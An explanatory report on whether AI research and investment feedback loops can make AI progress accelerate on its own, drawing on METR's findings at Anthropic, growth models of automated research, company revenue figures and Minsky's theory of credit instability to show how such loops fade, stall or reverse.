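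Models have mixed results on tests of research skill. Anthropic compared Claude's decisions about what to do next in a research project with those of human researchers. Mythos Preview made the better decision 64 percent of the time in April 2026, up from 50 percent for the models of 2025. In laboratories' system cards, models generally beat people who had 8 to 40 hours for an optimisation problem, but do badly at complex debugging. Chan and colleagues note that GPT-6 still fails some of OpenAI's debugging tasks that experienced researchers can solve in hours or days.

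### Why hours saved overstate progress

People are poor judges of how much time AI saves them. In spring 2025 METR ran a randomised trial with 16 experienced open-source developers and 246 tasks from their own to-do lists, allowing AI tools on some and forbidding them on others. Second Thoughts' *Not So Fast* recounts that the developers took 19 percent longer with AI but thought it had made them 20 percent faster. The calibration assumes no benefit in early 2025 because of this trial. The tools have improved a lot since then, so the slowdown is out of date, but people may still misjudge the benefit.

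AI also changes which work people choose to do. Someone who can produce a chart in two minutes will make charts they would never have spent an hour on. A commenter on Redwood Research's blog called "work acceleration" a nearly useless measure for this reason. This shift probably also explains why METR's respondents reported a threefold gain in speed but at most a twofold gain in value.

AI speeds up research less than it speeds up coding, because coding is only part of a researcher's job. Suppose a researcher spends half the week coding and AI makes the coding ten times as fast. The week's work now takes 55 percent of a week, so the researcher gets through about 1.8 times as much.

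A researcher who becomes several times as productive still needs chips for experiments. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers' pay made up about a third of the cost of training models. In a company that divides its budget sensibly, an input's share of spending roughly equals the elasticity of output with respect to that input. If labour's elasticity is one third, making staff twelve times as productive raises research output by the cube root of 12, or about 2.3 times. The rule is reliable only for small changes, and a twelvefold increase is very large. Still, the calculation shows how Anthropic's staff could be right about their own work while the company's progress only doubled.

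### Signs of friction

Plenty of evidence shows the kind of friction that Nathan Lambert expects to hold back progress. Help Net Security reported in September 2026 that OpenAI's agents needed human intervention in more than half of the 4-to-8-hour tasks they completed successfully. In *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?* (2026), Ramez Naam reads OpenAI's chart of performance on real research tasks as flat.

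In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents running Opus 4.8 the questions behind two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. Two cases are too few to show how often this happens, but they suggest that an agent can take over the engineering, which fills most of the hours in research, without taking over the work that determines whether the result is good.

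A loop with a lot of friction can still speed up research, and the friction can shrink as people learn to use the tools. Lambert is right about the outcome only if the remaining friction grows about as fast as the models improve. Evidence from inside Anthropic now suggests that it hasn't, at least over the past year.

### METR's investigation at Anthropic

As late as September 2026, Anthropic had found no sustained doubling of its own pace of progress. METR investigated the company for 11 weeks and reported on 5 November. It drew on benchmark scores for unreleased models, data on training compute, algorithmic efficiency and spending on AI agents, and about 15 interviews with staff. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by thezvi, quotes the main findings. Since October 2025, scores on Anthropic's version of the ECI have risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95 percent confidence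 interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR judges overall that capabilities on well-specified tasks are improving about twice as fast as they did from March 2024 to October 2025, though it wouldn't be surprised by 1.3 or 3 times.

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the speedup. According to a summary by Globaia, METR guesses that AI accounted for about 80 percent of it by October 2026, mostly by assisting researchers. AI couldn't yet make major contributions by itself to the most important parts of model training. METR thinks other causes played a large role in late 2025. New training methods can speed up progress without any feedback from AI. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) had already found an acceleration in three of four capability measures and attributed it to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering.

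The choice of index matters too. Todd's best guess, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, is that Anthropic's index contains more agentic and coding tasks than Epoch's, which depends more on mathematics at the top end. The research loop needs agentic and coding skills, so Anthropic's index is a reasonable one to watch, but it may exaggerate progress elsewhere. According to Globaia, adding other laboratories' models lowers the estimate.

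Outsiders can't check most of this. METR says that Anthropic redacted the majority of the evidence it found most informative, although METR could freely publish its main conclusions. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish replied that many of METR's conclusions match his own and that the redacted details would have shown competitors how to go faster.

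A loop well below the runaway threshold can still double the pace of progress. Suppose that each improvement leads to another half its size. The first is followed by improvements a half, a quarter and an eighth as large, and so on, and the total approaches twice the original. In the same way, if staff and chips keep growing at their old rates, an R of 0.5 in the model by Cunningham and colleagues eventually doubles the pace of progress and then holds it there. An R of 0.23 gives 1.3 times the old pace and an R of 0.67 gives 3 times, so METR's whole range is consistent with a loop that can't sustain itself. The calibration's R of 0.56 would give about 2.3 times.

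This doesn't show that R is below 1, because a loop above the threshold would also pass through a doubling on its way up. The difference would appear later, when the pace either levelled off or kept rising. METR saw no significant bottleneck in algorithms, compute or data that would stop further progress in the next 12 months. It also says that its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as it got more information.

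Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress". According to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), the company meets it if it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and AI is plausibly the cause. On 9 November, Anthropic wrote in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 that this model had not met the threshold, though it called the assessment uncertain. A day later, it told investors in a stock-market filing that the company had met the threshold, based on "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) points out that both statements can be true, since the first is about a single model and the second is about where the company expects its research to go.

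### What forecasters expect

In August 2025 METR asked experts and superforecasters, people with strong records in forecasting tournaments, how likely it was that the growth rate of effective compute would triple by 2029. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. The experts' median estimate was 20 percent and the superforecasters' was 8 percent. Both estimates now look low if Anthropic is at all typical. According to thezvi, METR's own team hadn't expected a substantial acceleration, and the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026.

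More recent forecasts are much bolder. In May 2026, Jack Clark of Anthropic gave a 60 percent chance that an AI system could autonomously build its own successor by the end of 2028. Chan and colleagues write that tentative extrapolations suggest AI will complete months-long research projects by mid-2028. They calculate that the pace of progress would rise tenfold in about a year and a half if full automation followed and the return to research stayed at the value they use. Cotra goes furthest, with a naive extrapolation that reaches superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds. It compounds only if R > 1, and a doubling of the pace does not show whether that condition holds.

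### Data that would settle it

The most useful missing number is how much more research a laboratory gets done when its model improves. A laboratory could measure this by randomly giving some teams a new model and others an older one, then comparing their results after a few months. The models should ideally be several ECI points apart, because a difference of 15 percent between research teams would be hard to detect. As an easier first step, Cunningham and colleagues suggest asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the staff, with twice the compute, and with both. The answers would show how soon a shortage of chips would limit the benefit of more AI labour.

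Laboratories could also publish how they divide research spending among people, experiments and inference, along with the training compute of models released since 2024. Those figures would replace the guesses used to estimate the return to research, where a plausible change is enough to reverse the calibration's conclusion. A record of which technical advances came from AI would also help. Much of this data already exists, since METR saw a good deal of it at Anthropic. Chan and colleagues want governments to consider making companies report such figures to regulators and outside auditors, who could check them without revealing them to competitors.

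## How does AI progress pay for more AI progress?

A better AI model brings in money from customers and investors, which its developer can spend on computing power and data for the next model. This investment loop can make progress accelerate even when the research loop is too weak to do so on its own. Economists have worked out how strong the two loops must be together for this to happen, but most of the quantities involved have not been measured. Rough figures suggest that the investment loop is now strong for a leading AI company but very weak for the economy as a whole.

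### An economy that can buy workers

Economies had an investment loop long before AI. People save part of what they produce and spend it on machines and buildings (capital), which let them produce more. The loop fades because machines need people to run them, and investment doesn't increase the population. If 1 percent more capital adds 0.4 percent to output and 1 percent more labour adds 0.6 percent, the loop strength is only 0.4.

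Companies can buy more AI to do work that people do now. If AI takes over a fifth of the tasks in making goods and services, a fifth of labour's 0.6, or 0.12, shifts to an input that companies can buy, and the loop strength rises to 0.52. If AI took over every task, the loop strength would be 1, and machines could keep building more machines without more people. In a review of the economic research, Trammell and Korinek conclude that fully automating production would dramatically raise the growth rate, but automating research alone might not.

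Without full automation, this loop stays below 1 unless technology also improves. AI can help improve technology, and the two effects reinforce each other.

### A network of research sectors

*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) presents a model in which AI does part of the work in both research and production. As in the Jones model, ideas get harder to find, but this model has several research sectors, and progress in one can speed up research in another. For example, better chips can run more AI researchers, which can work on algorithms or on the next chip.

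Sectors whose progress would fade on its own can accelerate together if each speeds up the other enough. Suppose that 1 percent better software speeds up software improvement by 0.6 percent, and 1 percent better chips speed up chip improvement by 0.5 percent. Software is then 0.4 short of the 1 percent threshold, and chips are 0.5 short. The pair accelerates if the effect of software on chip research, multiplied by the effect of chips on software research, is more than 0.4 × 0.5, or 0.2. For example, if 1 percent better software speeds up chip research by 0.4 percent, then 1 percent better chips have to speed up software research by more than 0.5 percent.

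With more sectors, the calculation needs a matrix that records how strongly each sector affects every other. Once the mix of improvements settles into a stable pattern, each round multiplies it by the matrix's dominant eigenvalue. Cunningham and colleagues explain that growth is self-accelerating when this number is above 1. Davidson and his co-authors call such growth explosive.

Davidson, Halperin and colleagues add an economic loop to these technological ones. AI workers raise output, and society spends part of the extra output on more chips and more research. According to *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, their summary for general readers, growth becomes explosive when each dollar spent on running AI eventually returns more than a dollar of output. Checking this in the simplest version of the model requires knowing labour's share of income, how quickly returns to research diminish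 in each technology, and what share of tasks AI does in each sector.

The resulting threshold is low. If AI took over the same share of tasks in every sector, including research, 13 percent would be enough. The extra AI workers make goods, but they also improve the chips and algorithms that all AI workers run on, which makes the whole AI workforce more productive.

Automating chip research matters most. Automating a task there does about ten times as much to bring on explosive growth as automating a task in final goods production, because returns to hardware research have diminished much more slowly than returns elsewhere. The effects also rise steeply as automation approaches the threshold for explosive growth. Automating 8 percent of tasks would double the economy's steady growth rate, and automating another 5 percentage points would make growth explosive. Feedback typically produces this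 steepness, since a loop of strength 0.5 doubles an initial push and a loop of strength 0.9 multiplies it by ten.

In the authors' best-known simulation, AI does all software research and 5 percent of the tasks in every other sector. Output then goes to infinity within six years, which they call a singularity. They set the simulation's parameters to match recent trends in AI progress but describe it as an illustrative back-of-the-envelope calculation. An economy only just above the threshold might take many decades to get to the same point, so "explosive" growth needn't be fast at first. (One of the authors, Anton Korinek, now works at the Anthropic Institute. He did this research while at the University of Virginia.)

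### What bottlenecks do to the result

The 13 percent figure depends on a common assumption about how tasks combine, known as Cobb-Douglas. Under this assumption, 1 percent more work on the automated tasks always raises the total amount of work by a fixed percentage, however scarce the human work becomes, so the total can grow without limit. If AI does 13 percent of the tasks, a thousand times as much AI labour raises the total about 2.5-fold, and a million times as much raises it sixfold.

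At the other extreme, the economy needs every task in fixed proportions. Even if AI did its 13 percent of the work instantly and at no cost, people would still have to do the other 87 percent. If everyone moved to those tasks, output could rise by at most 15 percent (1 ÷ 0.87 ≈ 1.15), however many AI workers were added.

Most real work probably lies somewhere between these cases. Davidson and his co-authors think such bottlenecks are important to the economics of AI. They cite the economists Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti on how growth would trail off. As AI workers become abundant, each additional one would add less, so the loop would weaken.

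They answer that AI could keep taking over new tasks. In the fixed-proportions example, cutting the human share of the work from 87 to 43.5 percent would double the maximum output, and each further halving would double it again. Growth can still be explosive if AI takes over tasks fast enough. This answers the objection but changes the claim, because with bottlenecks it isn't enough for AI to do a fixed 13 percent of tasks and leave the rest to accumulation. AI has to keep moving into work that people find hard to hand over, and we don't know how fast it will do that.

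The six-year figure also leaves out delays. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* points to limits on how much research can run in parallel. If an experiment depends on the result of an earlier one, adding researchers doesn't let it start sooner. The time it takes to build factories and data centres also delays the economic loop. According to 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast*, the loops outside algorithmic research may take five to 20 years to have their effect, compared with a few months for a loop in software.

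### Adding money to the research loop

Cunningham and colleagues use the same method to add money to their own model of AI research. Output in their equations can be the GDP of an economy or the revenue of a single AI company. Compute is no longer an outside input that they hold fixed, because the loop pays for it. Progress accelerates by itself if

research loop + money through training compute and data + money through experimental and inference compute > 1

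The research loop's part is the reproduction number R, which the calibration puts at about 0.56. The other two parts depend on how much more output a more capable AI produces. Spending on training compute and data improves the next model directly, while spending on experiments and on running AI researchers improves it through better algorithms.

In an example with invented numbers, ideas get harder to find at a rate (β) of 0.5, a 1 percent increase in AI capability raises the pace of discovery by 0.3 percent, and each 1 percent improvement in algorithms raises capability by 1 percent. R is then 0.3 × 1 ÷ 0.5 = 0.6, which is below 1, so the research loop alone would fade.

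Suppose next that 1 percent more training compute also raises capability by 1 percent, and ignore data. If 1 percent more capability raises output by 0.2 percent, spending on training compute contributes 0.2 × 1 = 0.2. If 1 percent more experimental and inference compute together speeds up discovery by 0.5 percent, spending on them contributes 0.2 × 0.5 × 1 ÷ 0.5 = 0.2. The total is exactly 1.

| Extra output from 1% more capability | Research loop | Money through training | Money through experiments and inference | Total |
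| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.6 | 0 | 0 | 0.6 |
| 0.1% | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| 0.2% | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1.0 |
| 0.3% | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 1.2 |

In the last row, money turns a fading loop into self-sustaining acceleration. The money doesn't have to fund research to speed up progress. If better models earned enough to pay for much more training compute, and that compute made the next models better still, progress could accelerate even if algorithms never improved.

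### Which of these numbers are known?

The condition that includes money depends on five elasticities that the simpler research condition doesn't, plus an assumption about investment. Cunningham and colleagues found good evidence for only one of them.

| Response | Evidence |
| --- | --- |
| Capability to training compute | About 6.5 when the ECI measures capability |
| Capability to data | Scaling laws relate data to a model's prediction errors, but laboratories publish almost nothing about what they spend on data |
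| Discovery to experimental compute | No direct estimate; an attempt to find out how well staff can substitute for experiments was inconclusive |
| Discovery to inference compute | No figures for what laboratories spend on it |
| Output to capability, whole economy | Little direct evidence |
| Budget to capability, one company | Revenue figures, but no credible estimate of how financing costs respond |
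| Investment to output | An assumption that it is exactly 1 |

How strongly a company's budget responds to AI progress matters most, because it multiplies every effect that depends on money. A starting point is the August 2026 update from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The group fitted a curve to the leading AI company's annualised revenue and found that revenue had grown tenfold for every 15 ECI points.

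In the earlier calibration, doubling training compute added about 4.5 ECI points. On the AI Futures curve, a gain of 4.5 points goes with a doubling of revenue. So a company that doubles its training compute could expect to double its revenue, which would pay for the next doubling. The strength of the loop through training compute alone would be about 1.

That is probably too high, since it attributes all revenue growth to capability. The next table shows the results if revenue grows more slowly, and if capability causes only half of the growth rate. It uses Epoch AI's finding that the best ECI score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024.

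| Revenue growth per year | Loop strength if capability causes all of it | If capability causes half |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3-fold (AI companies in general) | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| 5-fold | 0.7 | 0.4 |
| 7-fold | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| 8.6-fold (tenfold per 15 points) | 1.0 | 0.5 |

The fivefold and sevenfold rows are the range the AI Futures Project uses for the leading company's current growth, because it expects Anthropic's recent tenfold annual growth to slow. With the research loop at 0.56, money has to supply the missing 0.44. Most figures in the table are at least close to that, and they leave out spending on experiments and inference. If compute makes up two thirds of research costs and the return to research is 1, that spending would add another two thirds to each figure, and every row would come close to the threshold or pass it.

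A combined loop well above 1 should make the ECI curve upwards, but Epoch AI finds that the frontier has risen in a straight line since September 2024. Growth in Anthropic's own index has sped up since October 2025, and data centres take time to build, so the upward curve may still appear. Alternatively, the table may overstate how much revenue depends on capability.

Revenue may depend on more than how capable the models are. Customers are still learning to use existing models, so revenue would probably keep growing for a while even if nobody released a better one. The AI Futures Project notes that revenue also depends on profit margins and on how much of its compute a company uses to serve customers. Even if both stayed fixed, revenue might not keep rising exponentially with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI).

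The figures are also for one leading company, which can grow by taking customers from its rivals. If a better model brings in $20 million of new revenue, but $15 million of that used to go to other laboratories, the industry has gained only $5 million. Similarly, Cunningham and colleagues assume that a company can buy more chips without raising their price, which is often true for a single company but not for all the companies together.

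### Value created and value captured

AI companies collect only part of the value their models create. Cunningham and colleagues cite online experiments in which people stated how much money they would accept to give up AI chatbots. The answers implied that users gain substantially more than the companies earn.

In the three-part condition, a laboratory's share of the value weakens the loop only if the share shrinks as models improve, which lowers the elasticity. Suppose a better model creates 30 percent more value but competition cuts the laboratory's share from 20 to 16 percent. Revenue then rises by only 4 percent. If the laboratory instead always collects a tenth of the value, a 1 percent rise in value still raises revenue by 1 percent. A small share does make it harder for the laboratory to cover its costs, so it affects whether the loop is self-financed.

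Competition could easily push down the price of AI models. Algorithmic efficiency roughly triples every year, so a rival can match last year's best model with about a third of the compute. Buyers who are happy with last year's model can then ask for a lower price. A laboratory has to stay ahead of its rivals to keep its prices up.

Computing power has been getting cheaper for decades, so a dollar of revenue buys more of it each year. This can strengthen the investment loop even if revenue rises slowly, provided that chips get cheaper faster than AI services do.

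### Investors pay before customers do

Since investors finance most of the laboratories' spending, investment does not have to rise in proportion to output. If it rises by 0.5 percent for each 1 percent increase in output, both money terms halve, and the total in the invented example falls from 1.0 to 0.8. If investors are enthusiastic and investment rises by 1.5 percent instead, the total rises to 1.2. A change in investors' enthusiasm therefore affects the loop in the same way as a change in how useful the models are.

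For a laboratory, the more useful measure is how much its whole budget changes when its model improves. Suppose that customers supply a quarter of the budget and investors the rest, and that an improvement of one ECI point raises revenue by 8 percent and fundraising by 4 percent. The budget then rises by 5 percent. But if investors already expected the improvement, they may have paid for it in the last funding round. In that case, fundraising stays the same and the budget rises by only 2 percent.

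So a single measurement of how much funding responds to capability is unlikely to stay accurate. The response depends on how good a model is compared with what investors expected, and a model can be better than the last one and still disappoint them. What can happen after such a disappointment is part of the question of how loops reverse.

In Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), short for Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model, investment depends on expected future returns. The model has three connected parts. The first converts spending on chips, factories, data centres and research into effective compute. The second calculates which tasks AI can do with the available compute, and how many "digital workers" can do them. The third calculates the resulting economic output, some of which is reinvested in AI.

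An imaginary planner decides how much output to reinvest in AI. The planner tries to maximise people's consumption over time, giving less weight to later consumption, and in the basic version knows exactly how AI will develop. It may therefore invest heavily in compute years before AI has automated much work, if the eventual benefit is large enough. This is closer to how today's investors behave than reinvesting a fixed share of current output would be, though investors, unlike the planner, can misjudge how AI will develop.

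*GATE* also includes adjustment costs, which make it more expensive to expand the stock of compute quickly than slowly. A sudden rise in the investment budget buys less additional compute than it would without these costs, so assuming that investment responds one for one would overstate the strength of the loop in the short run.

Two optional settings move the model closer to real markets. One makes investors uncertain about how much compute automation requires and lets them revise their beliefs as they see results. Epoch AI expects this uncertainty to reduce investment and slow automation. The other makes the planner ignore some of the wider benefits of AI research, as a company would if it couldn't charge for them, so society invests too little.

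Even with both settings switched on, *GATE* has no lenders who can demand their money back, because a single planner makes all the decisions. Epoch AI chose this design to avoid arbitrary assumptions about how AI markets work. The model also leaves out data shortages. It is useful for studying how much it would make sense for an economy to invest in AI, but it can't show whether a laboratory with large debts could afford to invest.

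### How long can budgets outgrow the economy?

The loop looks far weaker for the economy as a whole. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives. Nine in ten reported that AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years. On average, the executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4 percent and output by 0.8 percent over the next three.

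If the ECI keeps rising by 14 points a year, 0.8 percent more output over three years is about 0.02 percent per point. The calculation that gave a loop strength of 0.3 to 1.0 for an AI company then gives about 0.001. The executives could be much too cautious, but their estimate would have to be several hundred times too low for the two loops to be equally strong.

AI companies' budgets can grow much faster than the economy because AI is taking a larger share of total spending. That share can't keep rising indefinitely. A budget that starts at 1 percent of an economy and triples every year would exceed the whole economy in a little over four years. Training compute has grown even faster, at four- to fivefold a year since 2010, although part of the increase came from cheaper chips.

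Halperin, who worked on both the NBER model and the paper with Cunningham, calls this problem "running out of GDP". Avoiding it would require AI to raise output across the economy fast enough to finance its own growth, as it does in the NBER model. The executives' answers show little sign of that so far. Until then, the investment loop depends on customers and investors moving money to AI from other uses.

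## What makes a loop reverse instead of merely slowing?

A loop reverses when it depends on something that can shrink, such as a stock of chips or a line of credit, and the shrinkage removes the means of replacing what was lost. The research loop runs largely on knowledge, which lasts, so it can slow or stop, but little of what it has built up can be lost. The investment loop runs on chips that wear out and on money that investors can stop providing. How easily it reverses depends on whether the money for chips comes from customers or from investors who expect growth.

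### Slowing, stalling and reversing

If a company goes from 100,000 AI chips to 150,000 in one year and to 200,000 the next, it adds the same number each year, but its growth rate slows from 50 to 33 percent. If it instead stays at 150,000 in the second year, its growth has stalled, and its purchases only replace the chips it retires.

If the company has 140,000 chips, its stock has shrunk, but the loop hasn't necessarily reversed. A fire may have destroyed 10,000 chips, and insurance may pay to replace them. The loop reverses if the smaller stock reduces the company's revenue or credit so much that it has only 120,000 chips the year after.

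A stall can also be harmless. A company waiting for an electricity connection may add no chips for a year while customers queue up, then grow again as soon as it has power. Whether a stall turns into a reversal depends on what the company's lenders and investors do in the meantime.

AI models don't have to get worse during a reversal. A trained model is a file, and its owner can keep using it as long as there are chips to run it. Better algorithms may keep raising capability for a while as the stock of compute shrinks.

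### Why the research models cannot reverse

In the Jones model, ideas do not depreciate and researchers cannot make a negative number of improvements, so the stock of ideas can never shrink. Suppose a laboratory's algorithmic efficiency is 100 and its researchers add 40 a year. If the laboratory dismisses half its researchers, and none of their work was duplicated, efficiency rises to 120 the next year instead of 140. If it dismisses all of them, efficiency stays at 100.

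Cunningham and colleagues keep this rule when they add AI as a researcher, so even a fading loop goes on raising algorithmic efficiency.

Real laboratories can lose knowledge when researchers leave, because some of what they know was never written down. A laboratory that lost most of its compute would also get little use out of methods that work only in large training runs. The basic research models leave out both problems because they hold researchers and training compute fixed.

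The other stocks are easier to lose, and losing some of them can lead to losing more:

- Chips break, or cost too much to run compared with newer ones. A company with fewer chips has less to rent out and less money for replacements.
- Lenders can refuse to renew a loan on the day it falls due. If one refuses, the others have more reason to worry about being repaid.
- Researchers can move to a rival. If they leave because their shares have lost value, their departure may push the shares down further.
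- Customers who doubt that a supplier will exist in two years may not build their software around its models, which makes its failure more likely.

### A loop that needs growth

In 1939 the economist Paul Samuelson published a simple model in which an economy's growth determines how much firms invest. *The Samuelson Oscillator*, a page from a website on the history of economic thought, explains the two effects he combined. Through the multiplier, investment spending becomes income for people who then spend part of it, so total output rises by more than the original investment. Through the accelerator, firms invest because demand has risen.

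The accelerator makes investment fragile. Suppose a factory needs one machine for every 100 items it sells in a year. It buys an extra machine when sales rise from 1,000 to 1,100, but none if sales then stay at 1,100. The machine maker loses an order even though the factory's sales haven't fallen.

The same arithmetic can describe an AI company. The numbers here are invented. The company's compute is worth K and loses 25 percent of its value each year. Yearly revenue is half of K, and the company spends a share s of it on new compute. Outsiders add four times the latest yearly rise in revenue, or take out four times the fall. Then

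next K = 0.75 × K + 0.5 × s × K + 4 × 0.5 × (K − previous K)

If the company reinvests a fifth of its revenue (s = 0.2), this becomes

next K = 2.85 × K − 2 × previous K

The table starts three such companies at 100. They differ only in how much they grow in the first year.

| Year | Growth starts at 50% | Growth starts at 25% | Growth starts at 20% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
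| 1 | 150 | 125 | 120 |
| 2 | 228 | 156 | 142 |
| 3 | 348 | 195 | 165 |
| 4 | 538 | 244 | 185 |
| 5 | 836 | 305 | 199 |
| 6 | 1,307 | 381 | 196 |
| 7 | 2,054 | 477 | 161 |

The growth rate of the company that starts at 50 percent climbs towards 60 percent. The company that starts at 20 percent slows down and then shrinks. The dividing line is 25 percent, where the growth rate stays the same.

When the middle company reaches 125, it then loses 31.25 to wear. Its own revenue buys 12.5 of new compute, and because revenue has risen by 12.5, outsiders add 50. The net gain is 31.25, which is again 25 percent. When the slower company reaches 120, it loses 30 to wear, buys 12 from its own revenue and gets 40 from outsiders. Its net gain is 22, or only 18 percent. Outsiders then give it less in proportion to its size, and its growth falls again.

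For the first few years, this looks just like fading. Growth falls from 20 percent to 18, 16, 13 and 7 before the stock of compute starts to shrink, by 1 percent and then by 18. A company that started at 24 percent would keep growing for another ten years before it shrank. So a long record of growth doesn't prove that a company financed this way is safe.

If the company now reinvests 70 percent of its revenue (s = 0.7), next K is 3.1 × K − 2 × previous K. For every 100 units of compute it has, it can buy 35 with its own revenue, enough to replace the 25 that wear out and add 10.

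Suppose both kinds of company have a year without growth, perhaps because a data centre opens late. Revenue hasn't risen, so outsiders add nothing. The company that reinvests 70 percent stays at 100 that year and grows to 110 the next. Outsiders then come back, and it reaches 141 the year after. The company that reinvests 20 percent stays at 100 and then shrinks to 85. In this model, a company can grow again after such a year only if it reinvests more than half its revenue, because reinvesting exactly half just covers wear.

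Investors' enthusiasm matters as much as the pause. Suppose outside investors add three times the rise in revenue instead of four. A company that reinvests a fifth of its revenue and is growing at 50 percent then slows to 35, 24, 14 and 3 percent, and in the fifth year it shrinks by 10 percent. It would eventually shrink however fast it was growing at the start. If it reinvested 70 percent of its revenue, its growth would keep accelerating despite the cut. A loop whose revenue covers its replacements can survive a pause or a fall in investors' enthusiasm that would reverse a loop financed by expected growth.

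### What the example leaves out

The 25 percent line is not an estimate for a real company. In the example, electricity, chip supply and the number of customers never limit growth, and algorithms don't improve. The example also assumes that revenue rises in proportion to compute even if every rival is adding chips, though in practice those extra chips would push prices down.

The rule also breaks down during a decline. It would make the next value in the table's last column 68 and the one after that negative, but a company can't buy a negative number of chips. Unless it sells chips, its stock of them falls by at most 25 percent a year, from 161 to 121 and then 91. If outsiders can stop adding money but can't take any back, the company can still reinvest its own revenue, and the stock falls by 15 percent a year. This is true of shareholders, who can sell their shares to somebody else but usually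 can't ask the company for their money back. Lenders can ask for theirs when a loan falls due.

Real investors don't apply a fixed multiple to last year's growth. They look ahead, and they may keep investing through a bad year if they understand its cause. Samuelson's model, which uses a straight-line accelerator, produces regular cycles only when its two parameters have an exact relationship. Otherwise the economy settles down or moves further from its equilibrium. In 1951, Richard Goodwin replaced the straight-line accelerator with a non-linear one.

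### A threshold of size

A different threshold appears if outside funding doesn't depend on growth. Jafari, Ozcinar and Anbarjafari (2025), in *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity*, combined equations for AI capability with one for the capital behind it:

yearly change in capital = r × K^ζ − δ × K − χ

Here K is capital, r is the rate of reinvestment and δ (delta) is the rate of wear. The exponent ζ (zeta) gives the returns to scale, and χ (chi) stands for running costs, which rise as AI becomes more capable.

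If there are no running costs and r is 0.05, δ is 0.25 and ζ is 1.5, reinvestment exactly covers wear when capital is 25. A company with capital of 36 reinvests 10.8 and loses 9, so it grows. A company with capital of 16 reinvests 3.2 and loses 4, so it shrinks, and as it shrinks it can cover a smaller share of its wear. If ζ were below 1, capital would instead return to the break-even point from above or below.

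So in this equation a company can fail to sustain itself because it is too small, whereas in the worked example it can fail because it is growing too slowly. Under the equation, a large company could go a year without growth and then continue as before, because its reinvestment depends on how much it has, not on how fast that amount has grown.

A fuller version adds outside funding, limited to a fixed multiple of capital. Suppose a company has no profits to reinvest, outsiders will provide funding worth up to 30 percent of its existing capital each year, and a tenth of that money goes on financing costs. After those costs, the funding adds 27 percent to the company's capital, while wear removes 25 percent, so its capital grows by 2 percent. If the limit drops to 20 percent, the funding adds only 18 percent and the company's capital shrinks by 7 percent.

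Jafari and colleagues don't study such declines in the preprint, because they are looking for upper limits on growth. Their equations also lack the conditions for a credit crisis. Outside funding has a cost, but the company builds up no debt to repay, and the funding limit depends on the amount of capital, not its market price.

The preprint's mathematics also has errors. One theorem gives a latest date by which capability must become infinite, but the formula produces a negative time for a system that starts below the required level. According to another result, capability stays finite in a case where the preprint's own inequality implies that it goes to infinity. The capital equation still usefully illustrates how wear can create a threshold, but the preprint's tests for ruling out runaway growth aren't reliable as they stand.

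### Debts that need another loan

In the worked example, outsiders take money out when revenue falls, but the example doesn't explain why. The economist Hyman Minsky's explanation was that many borrowers can repay an old debt only by taking on a new one. *The Financial Instability Hypothesis* (Minsky, 1992) divides borrowers into three groups by how much of their debt they can pay from income.

Suppose a company owes $100 million on its chips at 8 percent interest. If it repays the loan in equal instalments over four years, it pays about $30 million a year. If it earns $35 million a year after running costs, it can cover both the interest and the principal. Minsky calls this hedge finance.

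Now suppose the company pays only interest until the whole $100 million falls due at the end. With earnings of $10 million, it can afford the $8 million interest but not the final repayment, so it needs a new loan to pay off the old one. Minsky calls this speculative finance. If lenders want 12 percent for the new loan, the interest is $12 million, and the company can't pay even that without borrowing more or selling assets. It has then moved into what Minsky calls Ponzi finance, whether or not there is any fraud.

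The company's chips still work and its customers still pay. It moved from one group to another only because credit became more expensive. According to Minsky, this can happen to many borrowers at once when the authorities tighten credit to fight inflation. Those who can't borrow have to sell assets, and when many sell at once, asset prices are likely to collapse.

Chips make speculative finance riskier than land does. A landowner can renew the same loan for decades, because the land will still be there. But if chips lose 25 percent of their value each year, a lender who renews a $100 million loan two years after it paid for the chips has collateral worth only about $56 million.

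Minsky argues more broadly that prosperity itself makes an economy unstable. Over a long run of good years, speculative and Ponzi finance become more common, so the economy can turn down without an outside shock. The 1992 paper is a short summary and states this as a theorem without proving it, but it does explain why repaying debts can depend on future investment. In the simplest version of the theory, total profits equal total investment, so firms will earn the profits they need to repay today's loans only if firms keep investing.

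Much of the AI industry could depend on investment in this way. When a cloud company invests in chips, its spending becomes the chip maker's sales. The cloud company repays its loans from the rent that a laboratory pays for compute, and the laboratory may get that money from its own investors. The cloud company can look like a hedge borrower because its contracts cover every payment it owes. If investors stop funding the laboratory, those contracts may be worth much less than they appeared.

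A laboratory may have little or no debt and still be unable to pay what it has promised. Minsky considered firms with more equity more likely to be hedge borrowers, since they have promised less to lenders, but he counted any commitment to pay money at a set date as a liability. A five-year contract to rent compute is such a commitment.

### When the security loses its value

A company can also lose its credit because the things it has pledged as security fall in price. Kiyotaki and Moore (1997), in *Credit Cycles*, worked out how such a fall feeds on itself. Their economy has farmers who borrow to buy land. Only the farmer who started a crop has the skill to finish it, and lenders can't force him to stay. If he walks away, all they get is the land. They therefore never lend more than the land will cover:

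loan × (1 + interest rate) ≤ value of the land next year

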